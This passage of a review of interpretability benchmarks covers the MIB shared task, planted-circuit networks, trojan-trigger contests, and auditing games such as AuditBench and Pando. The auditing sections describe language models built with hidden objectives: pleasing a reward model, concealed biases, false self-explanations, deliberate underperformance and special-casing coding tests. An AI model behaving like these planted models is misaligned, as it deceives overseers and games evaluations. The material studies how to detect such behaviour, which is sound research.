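Measuring every edge's importance exactly requires patching each edge in turn and rerunning the network each time. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects together from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each activation changes. EAP-IG, a refinement, averages the gradients at several points between the counterfactual and the original. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods like these and methods that learn which edges to keep did best in this track. One version of EAP-IG was the strongest overall. Its CMD on the Mary and John task was between 0.01 and 0.04 for all four models, compared with about 0.7 for a random ordering.

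Some of this success may come from using the same intervention as the scorer. On the Mary and John task, a version of EAP that estimates the effect of replacing activity with an average had a CMD of 0.29 for GPT-2. The version that uses the counterfactual, as the official score does, had 0.03. MIB also includes one network with a planted circuit, where methods score higher for recovering the true edges. On that network the averaging version did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73), and the leading EAP-IG version came last of the five baselines with 0.71. A single artificial network is weak evidence, but it is the only place in the benchmark where faithfulness rankings can be compared with rankings based on a known circuit, and the rankings differed.

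Three teams entered eight methods:

- Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. They averaged the edge scores from three versions of EAP. Separately, they used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Their hybrid averaged all four sets of scores.
- Nikankin and colleagues started from EAP-IG's scores and changed how edges are selected. By resampling the training data ten times, they found that 9.1% of GPT-2's edges on the Mary and John task sometimes appeared to help and sometimes to hurt, and they filtered out unstable edges. They also reserved part of each circuit for edges that help, and used an optimiser to find the connected set of edges with the highest total score.
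- Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored whole paths from the network's input to its output instead of single edges.

Arad and colleagues report notable gains but no clear winner. The edge-selection entry had especially strong CMD scores, while the hybrid had the best CPR. The gains look smaller after a correction. In the official results, the baseline figures for EAP-IG are the ones Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set, whereas the entries' figures come from the private set. Mondorf and colleagues give the baseline's private scores for three pairs, which allow a like-for-like comparison. Each cell shows CMD first and then CPR:

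| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG baseline | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 |

(Arad and colleagues list the 0.54 under arithmetic on Llama-3.1. It probably belongs here, since Brunello and colleagues describe testing only these two tasks and models.)

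On these pairs, the edge-selection entry never beat the baseline on either metric. The hybrid raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 but left the average CMD at about 0.03. The clearest gain in the track was therefore on CPR, which rewards overshooting, and the baseline's CPR was already well above 1. On GPT-2, the hybrid's circuits performed the task better than the baseline's but did not match GPT-2's behavior any more closely.

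The tuning encouraged this, because Mondorf and colleagues chose the edge-pruning settings that minimised CMD − CPR on the validation data. CMD was typically a few hundredths and CPR was often around 2, so CPR made up almost all of the objective.

### Methods that worked on one model and failed on another

Path scoring tied for the best CMD on GPT-2, at 0.02, but on the same task with Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of a random ordering. On multiple choice, the edge-selection entry scored 0.07 with Gemma-2 and 0.45 with Llama-3.1. The EAP-IG baseline's public score on multiple choice with Llama-3.1 was 0.14.

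The same technique could also improve results on one model and worsen them on another. On the validation data for the Mary and John task, filtering out unstable edges cut Gemma-2's CMD from 0.056 to 0.035 but raised Qwen-2.5's from 0.025 to 0.285. A researcher who had tried the filter only on Gemma-2 would have reported an improvement. Exposing such cases is probably the benchmark's most useful function, and this depends on entrants covering several models.

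Nikankin and colleagues' optimiser found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the usual step-by-step selection did, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful. They suspect that the edge scores are poor estimates of each edge's true importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a reason why adding up such scores can mislead. In GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John task, backup heads hide the importance of the main name-mover heads. Patching the main heads as a group has an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When the researchers averaged over experiments that hold various later components fixed, so that these can't compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

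The baselines were harder to reproduce than they should have been. Mondorf and colleagues could not exactly match the published figures on the public test set, and they advise caution about their own public scores. Nikankin and colleagues' EAP-IG baseline had a CPR of 2.49 for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, compared with the 1.85 published by Mueller and colleagues. The two runs may have used different settings, but the gap is about 40 times the improvement Nikankin and colleagues report for the same model and task.

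A team can also do well in this track without explaining how the circuit works. Entries list or score edges, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB tests where a circuit is, not what its parts do. Wang and colleagues' step-by-step account of the Mary and John circuit would score no higher than a list of the same edges.

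### Swapping one variable

The causal variable track requires a more specific hypothesis. The organisers supply a simple program for the task, such as adding two numbers digit by digit, and pick one of its variables. The entrant submits a featuriser, its inverse (which turns features back into an activation vector), and a list of the features said to hold the variable. To test a claim about the carried one in addition, the organisers could proceed as follows:

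1. They run the network on 17 + 25, where the last digits add up to 12 and carry a one. They record the activation vector at the place the entrant chose.
2. They convert it with the featuriser and keep the values of the features said to hold the carry.
3. They run the network on 13 + 25, where nothing carries. At the same place they convert the vector, overwrite the carry features with the values from 17 + 25, convert it back and let the network finish.
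4. They compare the network's answer with the program's. With the carry forced to one, the program adds 13 and 25 to get 48.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The faithfulness score in this track is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of trials in which the network gives the program's answer. The example is a demanding test because the correct answers to the two prompts are 38 and 42, so the network can't reach 48 just by switching from one prompt's answer to the other's.

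Some variables make for a much easier test. In the multiple-choice task, one variable is the answer itself. Overwriting the entire activation vector at the best layer produces the expected answer 99 to 100% of the time, because it simply makes the network answer the other question. A perfect score there is no evidence that anyone has isolated a variable. Averages over layers are more informative, and the following table gives them for Llama-3.1, in per cent:

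| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carry | Order of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 | 46 |
| Select raw dimensions | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 | 66 |
| Select sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 | 58 |
| Distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 | 77 |
| Entry: orthogonal | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 | – |
| Entry: non-linear | 83 | 70 | 72 | – | 81 |

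Mueller and colleagues got their best results with distributed alignment search, which uses pairs of prompts to learn a rotation of the vector that puts the wanted variable in a few directions. Their most discussed finding is that sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw dimensions of the vector. The researchers trained a mask to select the relevant units in both cases, so the comparison is fair. Across the RAVEL, carry and multiple-choice variables for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, the sparse autoencoder features had the lower average in all 12 comparisons, but they were ahead at the best layer in 3 of the 12.

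This is good evidence that the tested autoencoders don't give researchers better units for variables they already have in mind. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because people also use sparse autoencoders to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, and a benchmark whose variables are chosen in advance can't measure how well they do that.

### The warning about the winning featuriser

Only one team entered the causal variable track, with two methods that extend distributed alignment search by adding a non-linear step during training. The orthogonal method passes the features through a function that squashes large values, and the non-linear method also passes them through a small neural network. Each gained between 8 and 12 points on the three city attributes with Llama-3.1. The orthogonal method gained nothing on the carry, which remained the hardest of these variables.

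Arad and colleagues describe the non-linear method as the best performer, but warn that its featuriser may have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. They cite a proof that such featurisers can locate almost any variable, even one the network does not have. Suppose the network stores the digits of 13 and 25 but no carry. The featuriser could work out the carry from the digits, present it as a feature and, when the organisers change that feature, rewrite the vector so that the network answers 48. The claim that the network stores a carry would then pass the test despite being false. A private test set would not prevent this, because the featuriser could do the same with sums it had never seen.

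The much simpler orthogonal method did about as well, so most of the gain does not seem to come from the extra neural network. That is mildly reassuring, but both methods used non-linear training, and Arad and colleagues ask for further controls before anyone concludes that the variables are in the model.

### A very small field

The first round of CASP drew 35 groups, and the first round of TREC drew 25 systems. MIB's shared task had four entries, each from a different team on paper, but eight of the nine people behind the featuriser entry had also worked on the ensemble entry, so there were effectively three separate groups. The topic was popular, as the workshop received 99 submissions that year, according to BlackboxNLP (2025), but only three of the accepted papers were for the shared task.

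The group behind the edge-selection entry, one of three groups that competed, included two of the shared task's organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov. Four of its seven members had worked on MIB. The automatic score left little opportunity for favouritism, and the group's results on the private set show no sign of an unfair advantage. But the organisers were also supposed to judge novelty, and people who designed a benchmark start out knowing more about what it rewards. CASP's rule that assessors may not enter the categories they judge would have prevented this problem, though it would also have excluded one of the three groups.

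The results table for CMD has 12 columns, one for each of the 11 pairs and one for the network with the planted circuit. The five entered methods fill 21 of their 60 cells. The three ensembles and path scoring each covered three pairs, and edge selection covered nine. None of the five has a reported score for the network with the planted circuit, the only column where a high score would have meant that a method had found the right answer. Arad and colleagues suggest that limited memory, running time or access to processors before the deadline may explain the gaps. They did not measure how much computing each method needed, so we can't tell from the results whether a method that needed a lot of computing performed well enough to justify it.

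Most entries also built on the same method, as CASP entries did once AlphaFold was available. The ensembles and the edge-selection entry all used EAP-IG, which Mueller and colleagues had already named as the best baseline. The competition therefore compared refinements of one approach more than it compared different approaches, though there were too few groups to tell whether the benchmark had narrowed anyone's choice of method.

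### The benchmark after the competition

mib-bench's *leaderboard* was running in August 2025, and the organisers kept it open to new entries after the competition. In 2026, however, researchers were also publishing MIB results that they had computed themselves, much as search researchers kept using TREC's collections at home. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) took MIB's two best attribution methods, replaced their gradient calculation with its own rule and reported CMD scores for Llama-3.1. *Matryoshka attribution* introduced a method that learns a ranking of components and reported that it significantly outperformed every baseline it tested, for circuits made of whole components as well as for circuits made of edges.

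Vaidyanathan and colleagues then examined the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution* and found that those for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task far overshot the full network, which raises CPR. On MIB's public test set, their own method, JuntaLearner, beat those circuits on CMD in a single run without tuning. Which of the two methods is better therefore depends on the metric, as it did for the 2025 entries. In both papers, the method's inventors ran the comparison.

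JuntaLearner also did better on two measures that Vaidyanathan and colleagues added. One patches the circuit itself and measures how much of the behaviour disappears, because the intact network may have other ways of doing a task that the circuit can do alone. The other subtracts the average damage that the same patching does to other tasks, which exposes circuits made of general-purpose parts. Neither is part of MIB's official score. The BlackboxNLP workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026) announced a Reproducibility Challenge to address the related problem of unreliable results.

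## Competitions in which the organisers planted the answer

MIB can't show whether a highly faithful circuit is the right one, because nobody knows what the right one is. Organisers can avoid this problem by building something into a network and asking other people to find it. Some plant a mechanism, and their answer key lists which parts of the network do what. Others plant a behaviour, such as a habit of flattering the user, and their key describes what the network does but not how. Planted behaviours are closer to what people hope to find in deployed models, but they are a weaker test of interpretability methods because a team can sometimes discover a behaviour just by talking to the model.

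### Programs compiled into weights

The most certain answer key comes from writing a network's weights directly. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. One of their programs reads a string of letters and gives, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program roughly as follows:

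1. It splits the program into operations. Here there are two: mark each letter as "x" or not, then average the marks up to the current position.
2. It lists every value that each operation could produce. The list is finite because the alphabet and the maximum length are known in advance.
3. It translates each operation into a piece of network. Marking a letter involves only one position, so it becomes a block that processes each position separately. Averaging needs information from earlier positions, so it becomes an attention head.
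4. It arranges the pieces in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on, gives every variable its own part of the activation vector, and writes out the weights.

The finished network has activation vectors of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running average. The answer key is exact, so a method that attributes computing the average to any other component is wrong. Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs that sort numbers and check whether brackets match.

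They acknowledge that the compiled networks are not necessarily realistic. Most of the weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, whereas ordinary training tends to pack many features into few dimensions. A method could do well on some of these networks just by listing the nonzero components. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the variables into fewer dimensions, but this leaves the zero components in place.

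### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

To get more realistic weights, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, planted circuits by training. They took a known circuit, usually from a Tracr program, and assigned each of its steps to a particular part of a new network that also had spare attention heads. They then trained the network to meet three conditions:

- On ordinary inputs, it gives the program's answer.
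- When the researchers patch an assigned part, the output changes exactly as the program's would.
- When they do the same to a spare part, the output stays the same.

They added the third condition to an existing technique. Networks trained without it passed the first two tests, but parts that were supposed to be idle still affected the output.

InterpBench has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit. Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. They scored the methods by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The best methods were ACDC, which patches edges to see which matter, and EAP-IG, later MIB's strongest baseline. The difference between them was not statistically significant.

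ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, based on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand and a few compiled programs, had found the two methods about equally good. Plain EAP did badly. Both it and subnetwork probing rely on gradients, which Gupta and colleagues noticed were very small in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks until they met the conditions perfectly. The way the organisers planted the circuits may therefore have put both methods at a disadvantage, but this can't be the whole explanation, because EAP-IG also uses gradients and did well. Yet the leading version of EAP-IG came last on MIB's planted circuit, which comes from InterpBench, so results on one planted network are a poor guide even to results on other planted networks.

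InterpBench's networks look more natural than Tracr's. Their weights are distributed like those of ordinarily trained networks, and ACDC's results on them were closer to its results on ordinary networks. But their answer key is less certain. When Gupta and colleagues set the activity of parts outside the planted circuit to zero, instead of patching them, some of those parts did affect the output. They say the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

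The networks are also tiny, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that fails on it will not work on large language models. The small gradients weaken that argument, since a method might fail on a planted network for a reason that does not apply to ordinary ones.

### Triggers hidden in image classifiers

Organisers plant a behaviour by training an existing network further on material that demonstrates or describes it. Contests with planted behaviours go back at least to 2020, when NIST began a series of 27 tasks on hidden triggers, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026). A trigger is an input feature that makes the network give a wrong output chosen by the organisers.

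One such contest was about interpretability. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), written by the organisers and entrants, describes an image classifier with 16 triggers. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label any picture "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork. The last four were also everyday objects, but the organisers kept them secret.

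Entrants had to produce pictures or captions that would help other people recognise the 12 known triggers. One hundred crowdworkers then tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5%, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. Yun and colleagues beat that with a program that generates image patches likely to cause the wrong label.

Competitors could use any method to guess the four secret triggers. Of the five entries, two got all four right, two got three and one got only one. Some of the wrong guesses may have described real associations in the network. A potted plant made the network classify an image as a punching bag, but one team guessed that the trigger was boxing gloves. An ordinary classifier might well associate boxing gloves with punching bags, but the guess was counted as wrong because the organisers hadn't planted that association.

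Both entries that found all four secrets compared the altered network with an unaltered one. Angus Nicolson's method lists the concepts that affect the altered network's decision but not the unaltered one's. This works well in a contest, but when a flaw arises in normal training, there is no clean copy to compare with. The four methods that the report describes in detail all used the network's gradients, so the results can't show whether testing the network without access to its internals would have been enough.

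Triggers that worked reliably were not easier to find. The style triggers fooled the network in 82 to 100% of pictures but were hard to identify, while the secret objects fooled it in only 18 to 40%. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, warns that finding such triggers is not enough to measure a tool's value.

Entrants did much worse in a similar 2023 contest on language models. They knew the harmful outputs and had to recover the phrases the organisers had planted to trigger them. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the best methods reached a recall of about 0.16, about the same as a simple baseline that sampled random sentences resembling the example triggers. Part of the difficulty was that other phrases also produced the harmful outputs, and entrants could not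 tell these unintended triggers from the planted ones. Organisers who plant triggers in this way therefore don't know every correct answer.

### Auditing games and AuditBench

In an auditing game, the organisers plant something in a language model, and people who don't know what it is try to find it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with four teams. The model's hidden objective was to please the reward model, a program that scores answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the teams' success to inspecting the features these produced. The Anthropic researchers also used techniques that need no access to the model's internals, such as getting the model to write the user's next message instead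 of its own reply.

Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed, and people who already know the answer cannot replay the game. In another 2025 game, questioning models from outside was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

AuditBench makes the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle bias towards Russia's interests and a tendency to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Asking the models about these behaviours rarely reveals them. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use at most one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

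The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools all worked from outside, with a second language model writing a wide range of prompts:

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Giving the model raw text to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Getting the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it | 51.6% |

Access to internals helped on some models. On models trained on documents describing the behaviour, five internal tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained on example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. Those figures exclude the models most thoroughly trained to conceal the behaviour, on which the internal tools lowered success by nearly 4 points. On the hardest of these models, no tool, including the best outside tools, beat chat alone by more than 2.1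 points.

In one case, the agent had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 with either of two outside tools.

AuditBench's results compare combinations of a tool and an agent, so they are good evidence about which tools helped this agent but weaker evidence about what each tool, or access to the internals, can reveal. Without the second language model, the three outside techniques did no better than chat. Internal tools sometimes produced the right clue, but the agent didn't follow it up. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general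 questions about coding. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable agent might make better use of such clues.

### When the model won't explain itself

Outside questioning may work well simply because many models reveal the planted answer in their replies. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each follows a hidden rule that uses one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models explain their decisions truthfully, a third give no explanation and a third describe a false rule.

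An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly, depending on what else it received. The last row shows results for a program that predicts without a language model, by trying out decision rules that fit the ten examples.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
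| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None (rule-searching program) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model's answers were truthful, prompting it for the answer was the best method. Otherwise, relevance patching did best, adding about 4 to 5 points. It uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affects the decision. Neither sparse autoencoders nor circuit tracing gave a reliable improvement.

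Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason by checking what determined the importance each method gave to a fact. Whether the hidden rule used the fact explained 56% of the variation for relevance patching, but only 2% for the logit lens, which reads activations partway through the network as if they were its final output. For the logit lens, the identity of the fact explained 47%. It was mostly detecting that the input mentioned a colour, for example, rather than whether the rule used the colour.

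The rule-searching program had no access to the models' internals, yet it matched relevance patching on the models that gave false explanations. It had the advantage of knowing what form the rules took, but some of the apparent benefit of looking at internals may still come from the agent's failure to reason well about the ten examples.

### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, or different in kind. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters by giving small models each of three harmless behaviours in seven different ways. The behaviours were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a tendency to bring up submarines in military contexts. The researchers adjusted the training so that all versions showed the behaviour about equally often.

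The versions still differed greatly in how easily interpretability tools exposed the behaviour. No training method consistently produced the easiest or hardest behaviours to detect, and the ranking changed with the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model. But the method most like a model's normal development usually produced some of the hardest behaviours to find. Second-generation models derived from the first set were also harder to interpret. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right answer 16.3% of the time on average for these models, compared with 41.1% for the first set as a whole.

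The tools also worked best when researchers could compare a model with its original, which had helped the two best entries in the SaTML contest too. These results suggest that many existing tests are too easy. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, and the behaviours were much simpler than deception.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to read, because the extra training may damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of Pando's models and found that their conversation quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Planting the same rules again with gentler training restored much of what the models had lost. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general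 knowledge (correlation 0.76).

The correlations don't prove that damage caused the poor results, since the training methods differed in other ways. But they do weaken Pando's negative finding about the logit lens. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models with planted behaviours often contradicted themselves, whereas leading commercial models rarely did. The commercial models are also more capable in general, so planting may not explain the whole difference.

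The realism objection is therefore correct, but a method's score on planted behaviours may be either too high, because the training left obvious traces, or too low, because the training damaged the model. Measuring this error directly requires a set of natural behaviours whose answers are known.

### Simulated genes and living cells

Biologists have made that comparison for a similar problem. Genes switch one another on and off, and researchers try to work out which genes control which from measurements of their activity. In the DREAM challenges, a long-running series of competitions, teams do this for simulated networks, where the organisers know every link. Some rounds also use living cells, where laboratory experiments have established some of the links.

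*Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) reports on the fifth round, which tested 35 methods, 29 of them from entrants, on a simulated network, the bacterium *E. coli* and yeast. The organisers hid the genes' names. According to *TIGRESS*, a paper on one of the entries, teams learned which network was simulated only after submissions closed. As in CASP, the teams could not tune their methods to the answers.

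Success on the simulated network did not reliably predict success on living cells. Two regression methods did best on the simulated network, two methods based on other ideas did best on *E. coli*, and two that combined several approaches did best on yeast. The table gives scores for the overall winner, GENIE3, and two later methods. The scores are taken from *KBoost*, which introduced one of the later methods. Each entry shows AUROC and then AUPR, which averages precision over all levels of recall.

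| Method | Simulated network | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 | 0.82 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.09 | 0.52 / 0.02 |
| ENNET (2013) | 0.85 / 0.44 | 0.61 / 0.05 | 0.51 / 0.02 |
| KBoost (2020) | 0.88 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.04 | 0.51 / 0.02 |

The two later methods raised AUPR on the simulated network by about half, but both did worse than GENIE3 on *E. coli*. On yeast, all three were close to guessing. These differences are not visible in DREAM's overall score, which combines the statistical significance of the results on all three networks. The later methods score over 300 and GENIE3 scores 41, a gap due entirely to the simulated network.

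Some of the drop from simulated to real networks comes from incomplete answer keys. Marbach and colleagues tested 53 predicted links that were missing from the *E. coli* database, and experiments supported 23 of them. Scoring against the database would have counted all 53 as errors. Missing links lower precision, but they should have little effect on AUROC because they are rare among the many gene pairs with no recorded link, so they are unlikely to explain the near-random results on yeast.

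Earlier rounds show how a method can depend on a particular simulator. The winner of the third round had an AUPR of 0.69 on one of the large networks, while the runner-up had 0.21. *ENNET* reports a widely held explanation that the winning method assumed the measurement noise followed a bell curve, as it did in that simulator. The organisers later changed the noise, and the method came seventh in the fourth round. *From Knockouts to Networks* tested one of the best methods from the noise-free second round on the fourth round's data, where it performed close to chance.

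Simulated data can also make a good method look bad. The organisers of the third round ran a well-respected algorithm on their simulated data and found that its predictions were no better than chance. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* explains that the signal the algorithm needed was almost absent from the data. The small gradients in InterpBench's networks may have made plain EAP look bad in the same way.

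### What a consensus of methods could do

Combining the entries worked much better than relying on the winner of any one test. Marbach and colleagues ranked every possible link by its average position in the teams' lists. Compared with the 35 individual methods, this consensus came first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, which gave it by far the best overall score. A consensus of 20 randomly chosen methods ranked first or second against those methods 98% of the time. The approach still worked when up to about a fifth of the methods were poor.

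Combinations of different kinds of method beat combinations of similar ones, so variety mattered as well as the number of methods. The hybrid entry in MIB's shared task had less variety because everything it combined was based on EAP.

The consensus was still unreliable for some parts of the *E. coli* network. Marbach and colleagues confirmed 10 of 12 new predictions for a gene that regulates a basic process, but none for a gene involved in digesting the sugar rhamnose. None of the experiments in the data had tested the bacteria with rhamnose, so the methods had little evidence about that gene. *Assessment of Network Inference Methods* examined the links that every method missed in five simulated networks and found that the data contained too little information to identify 56 to 86% of them, so no combination of the methods could have recovered those links. Interpretability researchers can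 collect more complete data, because they can record and alter every component of a neural network, whereas biologists can run only a limited number of experiments on a cell.

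## Tests of whether interpretability scores track real structure

Planted answers can test a method only on specially prepared networks. Researchers can test a method on any network, without known answers, by destroying whatever the method is supposed to explain and checking whether the explanation or its score changes. Researchers used the same logic to expose shortcuts in a language inference test by hiding the premise.

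### Explanations that survived random weights

A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to a network's classification of an image. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. By 2018 there were many rival methods, and their inventors often judged them by how convincing the maps looked.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several of these methods in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the map at each step. They also trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

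Plain gradient maps changed a great deal when the network's weights were randomized, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training data. A doctor who used Guided Backpropagation to check how a network reads scans could get nearly the same picture from an untrained network.

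Other methods gave mixed results. Some multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value, and their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the values had changed completely, so the maps no longer agreed with the original maps on which pixels counted for or against the label. The outline survives partly because of the multiplication. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels are zero, so their product is also zero and the digit stands out whatever the weights are.

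If a method fails such a test, that is a good reason not to use it to find faults in a network. Passing is a much weaker reason to use it, because a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also produce a different picture for every network.

### The dead salmon and its remedy

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so chance alone made some of them seem to respond.

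Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, got the same kind of result from a BERT model with random weights. When they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, several components of its activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for the number of tests removes weak correlations like these. Scores well above chance that a random network would also reach are a harder problem.

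Their remedy is to compare each result with random networks as well as with guessing:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Make B networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to the real network and to each random one, training a new probe every time if the method uses probes.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as well as the real one, and calculate p = (1 + count)/(B + 1).

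If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none matches the real network.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT comfortably beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on 100 random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced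 this to about 38%. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training those layers had added some information about location, but much of it was already in the embeddings.

BERT may still encode sentiment despite the sentiment result. A random network also gives different activations for "wonderful" and "dreadful", and a probe can probably use that difference to learn which reviews are positive. Comparing a probe only with guessing therefore credits the network with information that was already in the words. A fully randomised baseline shows what training contributed overall, while one that keeps the trained embeddings shows what the later layers added.

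### When several explanations fit

Comparisons with random networks can't show which explanation is correct when several incompatible ones fit the real network equally well. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If researchers test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero, the circuits with only A, only B, and both units are all perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both units but doesn't decide between the other two.

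Researchers can rule out the circuit with only B through an additional intervention, setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but that circuit predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate circuits. The backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small are an example of this kind of redundancy.

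Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. If several explanations fit, researchers should report all of them along with the uncertainty. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. They accept that researchers could still choose a question that favours their preferred explanation, but readers would see the choice.

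### A featuriser that can match any algorithm

Interchange interventions, which MIB uses to score claims about variables, are a stricter test because the network has to give one particular new answer. The result still depends on the featuriser that turns activations into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the featuriser can be any reversible function, there is always one with which any algorithm for a task passes the test perfectly. The proof makes five assumptions:

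- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

To see how the proof works, suppose a network adds two-digit numbers and somebody suggests an odd explanation. The network subtracts the second number from the first, stores the difference, then adds the second number twice. This always gives the right sum, but there is no reason to think that the network does it. A featuriser can make the claim pass as follows:

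1. Every input has its own activation vector, so the vector identifies the input. The featuriser turns the vector for 13 + 25 into two features, both equal to 0.1325. For 40 + 22, both features are 0.4022.
2. The claim is that the first feature holds the difference. Since 0.1325 identifies the sum, a lookup table can supply the difference, −12.
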